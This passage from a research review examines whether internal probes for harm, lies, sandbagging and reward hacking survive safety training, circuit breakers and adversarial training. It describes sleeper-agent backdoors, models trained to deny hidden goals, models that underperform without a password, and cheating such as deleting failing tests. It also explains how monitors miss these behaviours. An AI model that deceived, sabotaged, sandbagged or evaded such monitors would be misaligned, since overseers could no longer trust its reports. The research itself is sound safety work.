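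| Activation patching | Copies activations between versions at chosen tokens | From mid-depth on, the tokens after the text carry the change |

In the upper third of the network, moving a probe between versions of a model lowered $d'$ by 0.7 to 1.9 at the prompt's last token. At the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. This test is easier to pass than real use of a frozen probe, because Laubrock rescaled each version's activations separately, which hides any uniform shift. Many of the probes also had the maximum measurable score, so only the chat messages provide a demanding test, and the largest loss for any model on those was 0.16.

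Stitching together layers from the two models showed that fine-tuning had changed more than the final layers. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. The opposite hybrid scored −0.50. Both scores fall outside the range between the two original models, so stitching adds effects of its own. It also shows only which weights can produce the difference, not where the model computes it.

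At layer 16, copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned Apertus left the judgment at chance. Copying the base model's activations for the question that followed the text raised $d'$ to 0.41, almost the base model's level. Supervised fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text when processing the question. Below layer 14, however, the text activations accounted for between a fifth and two thirds of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2.

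The result was the opposite for judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The next table gives $d'$ for probes at the prompt's last token and for the models' answers. The highest measurable value is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answer, base | Answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
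| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The activations of every base model held the right answer in a form that a linear probe could read perfectly. Four of the six models failed to use it well, and post-training repaired their answers while the probes stayed at or near the maximum. (The two Gemma base models rarely gave either of the requested answer words, so their scores are less reliable.)

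Patching showed that fine-tuning changed the representation, although the table might suggest that it didn't. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. The base model's upper layers could use the new activations without retraining, so fine-tuning had changed their input rather than how they processed it. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so the fine-tuned OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement differently even before the task appeared in the prompt. The corresponding peaks were 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

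A probe fitted on simple statements also performed differently on negated statements after fine-tuning. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked negated statements in the wrong order, with $d'$ at −1.28 and −1.43. When Laubrock fitted and tested the probe within the fine-tuned versions, the values were 0.69 and 3.05. A probe refitted for negated statements scored perfectly in both the base and fine-tuned versions, so it couldn't detect this reorganisation.

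Post-training also weakened some signals. In four of the six model families, refitted authorship probes at the prompt's last token did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. The largest drop in $d'$ was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries.

Laubrock suggests that the training data determine whether a judgment gets better or worse. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, and a search found none to judge authorship. To test the effect of such data, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The added examples raised the answers' $d'$ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages, where the cues that mark AI news indicate the opposite. Probe results at the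 tokens of the text hardly changed in either case.

Refusal training might work similarly, with a modest number of examples teaching the model to act on a distinction it already represents. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* found that harmfulness directions from late pretraining checkpoints steered the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from any post-training checkpoint steered it much more effectively. This suggests that the base model has a usable harm direction, and that post-training either moves it or connects it more firmly to behaviour.

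### Reused neurons and hidden knowledge

If training mostly redirects what a model already has, individual neurons should keep their functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuned models included some with deliberately trained backdoors and some that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. An auditor could therefore use the neurons to help find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

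Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to delete dangerous knowledge. That purpose makes it a hard test of the idea that training leaves information in place. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, describes a test of 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When they had to choose a letter, some models scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

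The report describes two ways of hiding an answer. Some methods disrupt the computation whenever the text is about cybersecurity, much like a backdoor triggered by the topic. With two of these methods, removing a single direction of shift from the activations raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other methods let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons returned some of the suppressed answers to first place.

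This resembles the result in GPT-2, where DPO also reduced toxic output without deleting the vectors that produced it. Deletion may still be possible, since nine of the 23 models failed the probability test and their knowledge may be gone or only better hidden. But a harm signal should be harder to erase than a fact. A model can't use the prompt to recover a fact that is gone from its weights, whereas every harmful request contains evidence of harm.

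### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the popularity of probing to studies of grammar in neural networks between 2016 and 2019. They warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information.

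In Laubrock's experiments, the truth of every negated statement could be decoded perfectly from the Apertus base model, yet the model still ranked the statements backwards. For authorship, simple word statistics matched or beat the probes. A probe on the average input embedding of the chat messages, before any layer had processed them, reached a $d'$ of 1.48, slightly above the median for probes deep in the networks. The deep probes may have detected little more than the words of the text, carried along in the residual stream.

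Interventions provide better evidence of use, but they also have weaknesses. Steering can push activations into states that no real prompt would produce. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their supervised Llama model strongly towards refusal, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero, so a change in its refusals at that strength would be weak evidence of how it normally decides. An edit can also affect the answer through a different pathway than the researcher intended. The reply inversion task shows that a model can respond to the harmfulness direction, but not whether it ordinarily relies on that direction when it refuses.

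An internal monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the signal it reads, because a probe needs only something that separates the classes. Whether the model uses the signal matters more for predicting how the next round of training will affect it. Training that changes refusals will probably also change a signal that drives them. Ordinary safety training doesn't specifically remove or preserve a signal the model doesn't use. Such a signal may persist only because the model's activations still carry information from the prompt.

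Choosing a signal that is independent of the model's decision also means catching fewer harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on the reworded requests at each layer, at both tokens. No layer at either token gave a score that was both independent of the model's decision and better than it at catching harmful requests. At the template's last token, the score began to catch more harmful requests than the model's refusals did at about the same depth where it began to follow the model's decision.

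## Adversarial training and training on representations

Ordinary refusal training and DPO compute their losses from replies, so they change a model's activations only as a side effect. Other methods target the activations directly, by perturbing them during training or including them in the loss. Researchers designed most of these methods to make models resist jailbreaks. The methods could change the harm signal far more than ordinary safety training does.

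A model trained to refuse even when an attacker tampers with its activations may need a clearer internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which would strengthen the signal that monitors rely on. But some methods deliberately push harmful activations away from their original direction, which could scatter the signal or leave an existing probe pointing in the wrong direction. New probes fitted after several kinds of such training worked about as well as probes on the original models. None of those experiments included a frozen harm probe, so the effect on an existing monitor is still only a prediction.

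### Refusing under attack

Ordinary adversarial training searches for attacks in the form of text, which is slow because the search can only swap one token for another. Many methods therefore let a simulated attacker adjust vectors inside the model, which gradient descent can do efficiently. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, give the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

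$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the perturbation $\delta_i$, $g_\theta$ is the rest, $y_i$ is the desired reply to prompt $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. In embedding-space adversarial training, $f_\theta$ only looks up the token embeddings. In latent adversarial training, $f_\theta$ also includes some of the model's layers, so the perturbation changes the residual stream.

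In this form, the attacker only tries to make the desired reply less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target, a harmful answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal.
2. Run the request through the model and add perturbations to the residual stream at the prompt's tokens. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they did this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
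3. Adjust the perturbations to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, while keeping the perturbation at each layer below a fixed length.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses anyway.
5. Also train on ordinary conversations, or penalise changes in the model's predictions on them, to preserve its normal behaviour.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced a related training method, ReFAT, that uses a simpler attack. ReFAT deletes the refusal direction from the model's activations while training the model to refuse harmful requests. This imitates a real attack better in some models than in others. In Gemma-2B, harmless requests have components near zero along the refusal direction, so the deletion makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one. In Llama-3-8B, the components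 of harmless requests are not near zero, so the deletion may produce activations unlike those of any real prompt.

Methods that perturb or retrain activations generally make models harder to jailbreak, though none stops every attack and some make models refuse more harmless requests.

### Does robust refusal need a stronger harm signal?

A geometric argument suggests that latent adversarial training should sharpen the signal. Let $h$ be the activations for a harmful request at the perturbed layer, across all the prompt's tokens, and let $b$ be those for a harmless request of the same length. Later layers compute the reply from these activations alone. If $h$ and $b$ are no more than $\epsilon$ apart, the attacker can turn $h$ into $b$ exactly, and the model has to give both requests the same reply. A model that refuses the harmful request under every allowed attack and still answers the harmless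 one must therefore satisfy

$$\lVert h - b \rVert > \epsilon$$

This condition doesn't guarantee a better probe. Unrelated prompts may already be further apart than $\epsilon$, in which case training doesn't need to change anything. A model could also double the length of all its activations, which would double both the distance between the classes and the spread within them, leaving the separation $d'$ the same. And different pairs of requests could move apart in different directions, which wouldn't help a linear probe. The argument makes sharpening plausible, but we would have to measure it to know whether it happens.

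Abbas and colleagues measured a related change in Llama-2-7B-chat. They took the released chat model as an example of supervised safety fine-tuning and trained two variants of it, one with perturbed embeddings and one with a perturbed residual stream at layer 4. They paired 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 100 harmless ones from Alpaca and calculated the difference in activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find perpendicular directions in these differences, ordered by how much of the variance each accounts for.

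| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Top direction | Next direction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| With embedding-space adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| With latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | about 74% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal, although they had expected the perturbations to spread it over more directions. About three quarters of the increase in concentration over the released model came from the second direction, so refusal went from one dominant direction to two. Embedding-space training slightly reduced the concentration.

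These percentages don't show whether a harm probe would work better. A probe's accuracy depends on the gap between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the spread along the probe's direction, while the SVD shares depend on everything that differs between the paired prompts, including topic and style. If the perturbations made activations vary more along the second direction for both harmful and harmless prompts, that direction's share would rise without helping a probe.

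Abbas and colleagues also plotted the last token's activations along their two main directions of variation (principal component analysis, or PCA). The harmful and harmless groups appeared less separate after latent adversarial training. This is weak evidence for the opposite prediction, that such training scatters the signal, because a probe can use directions that the plot leaves out. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) plotted Llama-3-8B's activations in the same way and saw only marginal separation between harmful and benign replies. The two plotted directions held 6.7% of the variance, and a probe that used all 4,096 coordinates classified 99.7% of the tokens correctly.

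Refusal can also be robust without being concentrated. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread the training gradients over more directions and make removing the refusal direction less effective. So the geometry can depend on the wording of the refusals as well as the choice of attack.

### Circuit breakers push harmful activations away

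Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, include the activations in the loss. The aim is to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, so that the model can't continue such text even if a jailbreak gets past its refusals. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations with those of the model in training. With $h_s$ and $h'_s$ for the old and new activations on harmful text, and $h_r$ and $h'_r$ for those on text whose processing should stay the same, the loss is

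$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_s, h'_s)\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_r - h'_r \rVert_2$$

The cosine term pushes each harmful activation towards a right angle with its original. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so the push stops once the angle reaches 90 degrees. The distance term keeps the other activations close to their originals. At the start of training the cosine term has all the weight ($c_s = \alpha$, $c_r = 0$), and by the end the two terms have equal weight ($\alpha/2$ each).

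The training text determines which tokens' activations change most. Zou and colleagues often removed the user's request from the harmful examples and kept only the harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, they also included refusals of harmful requests in the text whose activations training should preserve. The loss therefore mainly changes activations on harmful answers and keeps those on refused requests close to their old values. This suggests that a frozen probe should stay more accurate when it reads the request than when it reads the reply, but Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

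For a probe that reads the reply, an idealised calculation shows how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Training then turns the harmful average to a new position $\mu'$, at right angles to both, without changing its length. A frozen difference-of-means probe points along $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, so it gives $\mu'$ a score of

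$$(\mu^+ - \mu^-) \cdot \mu' = 0$$

which is exactly halfway between the old harmful and harmless scores, as in the earlier example of a halfway drift, where the old threshold missed most harmful requests. A refitted probe would gain from the same change, because the distance between the two averages grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.9}$, or about 3.2.

But the loss requires a right angle only with the original harmful activation, not with the harmless average, so the frozen probe's score for $\mu'$ could be up to 4.4 times as far from the midpoint as the old harmful score was, on either side. The probe could flag harmful text more strongly than before, or rate it as safer than ordinary harmless text. Zou and colleagues also found that the length of the activations often rose dramatically once the circuit breakers took effect, which would widen the range further.

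They observed the rerouting in a test where they gave the model the start of a harmful answer. From layer 10, where the training first acted, the cosine similarity between activations before and after training changed sharply while the model was still reading the supplied text. They suggest that a probe could detect this change and stop the reply, which would make the rerouting a signal for a monitor.

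Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring instead of rerouting. They left the model unchanged and halted a reply when a probe flagged any token in it. Averaged over five test settings, Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the probes. Zou and colleagues note that a developer could use both methods together, but they fitted these probes to the original model and didn't try them on the rerouted one.

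*Training with Honeypots* (2026), which combines the circuit-breaker loss with a loss similar to DPO's, warns that a model might learn to shift or disguise its harmful representations without becoming much less likely to give harmful replies. That would be the worst case for a frozen monitor, because the model would still produce harmful text but the monitor would no longer detect it. The paper presents this as a risk, not as an observed result.

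Duan's benchmark of frozen probes can't settle the question, because it tested only low-rank fine-tuning and quantisation. The effects of those updates may not predict the effects of circuit breakers, which are designed to change harmful activations.

### Training that separates the classes on purpose

The circuit-breaker loss compares each activation with the original model's activation for the same input, and never compares harmful activations with harmless ones. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss therefore has no term to separate the two classes or to keep harmful activations together. A successor, RepBend (*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, 2025), pulls harmful activations together but still has no term to separate the classes.

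Simko and colleagues added one. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the old and new activations for a harmless example, $\bar h'$ the average new activation for harmful examples, $d$ a measure of distance and $m$ a margin. The term is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(b, b') - d(b', \bar h') + m\big)$$

The loss term for harmless activations reaches zero only when each activation is closer to its position before training than to the harmful average, by at least $m$. A corresponding term pulls each harmful activation towards the harmful average and away from its position before training. If the training succeeds, a refitted probe should separate the classes easily, but a frozen probe might still fail because the harmful cluster has moved.

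Simko and colleagues tested how evenly these methods move a model's representations of harmful text when the text's form changes. For each of 159 harmful behaviours, they translated the text into five languages or randomised its capitals, then found the variant whose representation had moved least in training. On average, circuit breakers moved that variant 63% as far as the original wording, and the new method moved it 80% as far. A monitor that relied on the new position could therefore be less reliable on unusual forms of harmful text, particularly after circuit breakers. This is an inference from the distances, because Simko and colleagues didn't fit a harm probe.

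### Refitted probes still work

Three experiments fitted new probes after this kind of training, and all found that the signal survived. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026) tested ReFAT and a method meant to make harmful and harmless activations statistically alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues fitted probes to the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B released by Zou and colleagues. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) tested RepNoise, which is meant to remove harmful information from the activations.

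| Training | Type of probe | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Matching harmful and harmless activations | Linear, best layer | 99.2% → 98.8% to 99.3% |
| ReFAT | Linear, best layer | 99.2% → 99.2% to 99.3% |
| Circuit breakers | Small neural network, one layer | 99.7% → 99.9% |
| RepNoise | Linear, average over layers | 0.3 percentage points lower |

The matching method is the most direct attempt to remove what a linear probe uses. Merchan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own refusals and answers while penalising the difference between the class averages at each of its $L$ layers:

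$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \mu^+_\ell - \mu^-_\ell \rVert_1$$

Some versions also penalised differences in covariance, the way activations vary within each class. Belrose and colleagues had earlier proved that if the class averages are exactly equal, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activations. Yet in every version, a new linear probe at the best layer was about 99% accurate.

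Several factors probably explain this. The training estimated each average from small batches of prompts, so it could match the averages only approximately. The penalty also measured absolute distance, but a linear probe does just as well if the gap between the classes and the spread within them both shrink tenfold. More fundamentally, the model was also learning to refuse selectively, which requires a harm signal somewhere. Merchan and colleagues write that "robustness is distinct from erasure" and argue that chance-level probe accuracy wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

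Their ReFAT results bear on whether robust refusal needs a stronger signal. If probe scores are normally distributed with equal spread, accuracy at the best threshold is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $d'$ is the separation between the classes. Probe accuracies of 99.2% and 99.3% then correspond to separations of about 4.8 and 4.9, so the signal at the best layer was about as strong after ReFAT as before. After ReFAT, the model refused every harmful prompt in the test, up from 98%, but it also refused between 21% and 24% of harmless prompts, up from 8%. It was more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt, with no sign that it distinguished them more sharply.

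This evidence comes from one small model, with one training run per condition. Reporting only the best layer could also hide losses at the layer a monitor reads, and Merchan and colleagues' other tests suggest that one version of matching moved refusal information towards the last layers. The prompts were probably also easy to classify. Duan's harmfulness probes separated the classes less well on prompts from the same source, WildGuardMix. But Merchan and colleagues built their training set from harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so a probe could partly rely on the coming refusal.

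RepNoise goes further than matching, because it tries to make harmful activations indistinguishable from random noise. Rosati and colleagues designed it to stop people from fine-tuning an open model for harmful purposes. Its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term preserves performance on harmless text, the noise term pushes activations on harmful text towards a Gaussian distribution, and the ascent term makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. With $\beta = 0.001$, the average accuracy of new linear probes on harmful and harmless question-answer pairs fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Rosati and colleagues report that a much larger value, $\beta = 4$, removed more of the information.

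The small loss is not very surprising, because Rosati and colleagues define the information they want to remove by how well the activations predict harmful text. Predicting that text requires far more detail than labelling it as harmful. Also, if training turns only the harmful activations into noise, the noise distinguishes them from harmless ones. To erase the label, a method would have to make harmful and harmless activations look the same, as Merchan and colleagues tried to do.

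The circuit-breaker result shows that the signal survived, but not that it got stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their probes on the same collections of text that had trained the circuit breakers, so the probes were separating examples that the training had already pushed apart. They also split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could be in both the training and test sets. Their nonlinear probes read layer 31 in the original model but layer 20 in the rerouted one. The rise from 99.7% to 99.9% could come from any of these choices.

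Bullwinkel and colleagues then tested the probes on harmful replies that an attacker had elicited gradually over several turns. In both versions of the model, the probes generally classified less of the final reply as harmful when the input included more of the earlier conversation. Circuit breakers had kept harmful and benign text easy to separate on familiar examples, but they hadn't made the signal reliable in long conversations.

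## Models trained to deceive or to cheat

Probes for a model's own conduct have a less stable target than harm probes do. Researchers have few natural examples of models that knowingly lie or cheat, so they usually create "model organisms" by fine-tuning models to misbehave. They know which behaviour they trained into the model, so they can check whether a probe detects it correctly. But this behaviour may be represented differently inside the model from behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

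### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training also taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately, which made the misbehaviour harder to find.

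This is a bad result for safety training, but it suggests that a monitor would still have an internal signal to detect, because a model that sabotages code only when the year is 2024 has to distinguish 2024 from other years before it writes the code.

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes distinguished prompts that would trigger sabotage from prompts that would not. One probe used only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The difference between their middle-layer activations gave a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe read the prompt's final token, before the model had written any code. The same method did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, so the backdoor training had created the signal.

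That is not a before-and-after test of safety training. Anthropic identifies the probed models by their base model, the method that planted the backdoor and the dangerous behaviour, not by any safety training that followed. A direct test would be to freeze the probe, put the sleeper agent through safety training and run the probe again.

The signal was also suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to danger reached 0.987. In some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

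Later work strengthened this objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with their original models on the first five tokens of random web text. Even on this text, the average difference in activations contained information about the fine-tuning, and adding that difference to the model's activations produced text that resembled the training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified specific details of the training objective over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model learned the planted behaviour less well.

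Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.9997 in four of the five models. But low-rank fine-tuning left a mark that probes could detect almost perfectly regardless of the training data, and the apparent dishonesty direction performed near chance on paraphrased questions. Zolfaghari considers this mark and the dishonesty signal largely separable. Even so, a probe that distinguishes a dishonest model from an honest one may be identifying the model rather than detecting dishonesty. Comparing lies and honest answers from the same model would be a fairer test.

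### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Instructing a model to lie is an easier way to get such a comparison. Apollo Research built its deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Apollo reported that the probe caught more than 95% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat.

That figure was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses. With the threshold set on whole-response scores, the probe caught 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be stricter, so the original one had produced a false alarm rate above 1%.

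Cooney and colleagues tested whether lie detectors work on lies that models have been trained to tell. They fine-tuned 13 reasoning models to hold a secret and deny it. One believed the user was female, for example, and another deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the secret. For comparison, they prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that those models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

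They tested an Apollo-style probe and a new one, Did-You-Lie, which reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions, without any activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

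| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the Apollo-style probe's separation halved, from about 1.9 to 0.95 standard deviations. At the lower separation, a threshold with 1% false positives would catch about 8% of lies, so balanced accuracy should be near 0.5.

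These losses arose because probes fitted on prompted lies did not generalise to lies the models had been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues refitted every detector on each model organism, so outdated monitors can't explain the losses. To separate the effect of training from that of the secret itself, they also gave ordinary models the gender secret in a system prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on this prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The Apollo-style probe did poorly even on the prompted version, which suggests that it doesn't generalise to this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained.

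Other studies also find that deception probes work in some cases but not others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompts used. Probes matched to a type of deception were more useful than any single universal probe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe two models, Cedar and Oak, trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Probe scores were clearly higher when the model was underperforming than when it had the password for Cedar, but not for Oak.

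A larger probe with more varied training data did much better on Cooney and colleagues' models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the assistant's last reply contradicted something it knew. Nearly all the lies are evident from the conversation, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Their strongest probes read six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange. To score a reply, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels any bias from the rest of the conversation.

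They tested eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each denied having various hidden goals, one of which it had. With the written reasoning removed, the probe told true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 in five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 in the two with a gender secret. In the eighth, which underperformed at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. Traces left by fine-tuning can't explain the good results, because both kinds of denial came from the same model. The topic of the question can't fully explain them either, because the AUROC was 0.995 when two models denied the same goal, which only one of them had.

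So trained lies can leave a readable signal that a simple probe fitted on prompted lies will miss. It is less clear how much the activations contribute, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also detected the lies about as well without a probe. They measured how much more probability the model gave to admitting the lie than to denying it when asked the follow-up question. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

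The probes were more clearly useful on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Those agents were following instructions, so the result doesn't show how well probes detect sabotage that comes from training.

### A probe can fail while the truth stays readable

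Reinforcement learning can make deception probes fail more severely. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after training with checkable rewards, although the training did not target the probe. A score below 0.5 does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth.

Jayabahu uses a small game to show that a flaw in how researchers fit the probe can produce the same result. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewards the model for telling allies the secret bit and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu then tests whether a probe can read the secret bit just before the model answers.

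Suppose the researcher fits that probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true bit and the answer that the game calls for are identical in every example, so the probe may learn either one. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that for any fixed set of scores

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

A probe that has learned the answer will therefore score near zero as a truth detector, even if the truth is still easy to read. To test whether it is, Jayabahu fitted a second probe on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the true bit. The table gives the results at the final layer.

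| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only: AUROC | Probe fitted on both: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

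The last model gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which made it wrong about half the time. Its ally-only probe still mostly tracked the truth, so the ambiguity doesn't always reverse the score.

Refitting a probe can help check whether a signal survived, but refitting on honest examples alone can make a surviving signal look lost. In a related test, Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Including labelled lies when refitting fixes this, but a developer who has not yet caught the model lying may not have any.

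The game is much easier than real monitoring. Its prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy. In a harder version, where a Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably in that version. The experiment shows that a low probe score is not enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth internally, but it doesn't establish why Taufeeque and colleagues' probes failed.

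### Cheating on the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might delete a test that its program fails. Unlike a lie, this leaves evidence in the output, so researchers can label it without determining what the model believes.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a monitor to tell the two versions apart using sparse-autoencoder features, and applied it unchanged to models whose training data was 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking.

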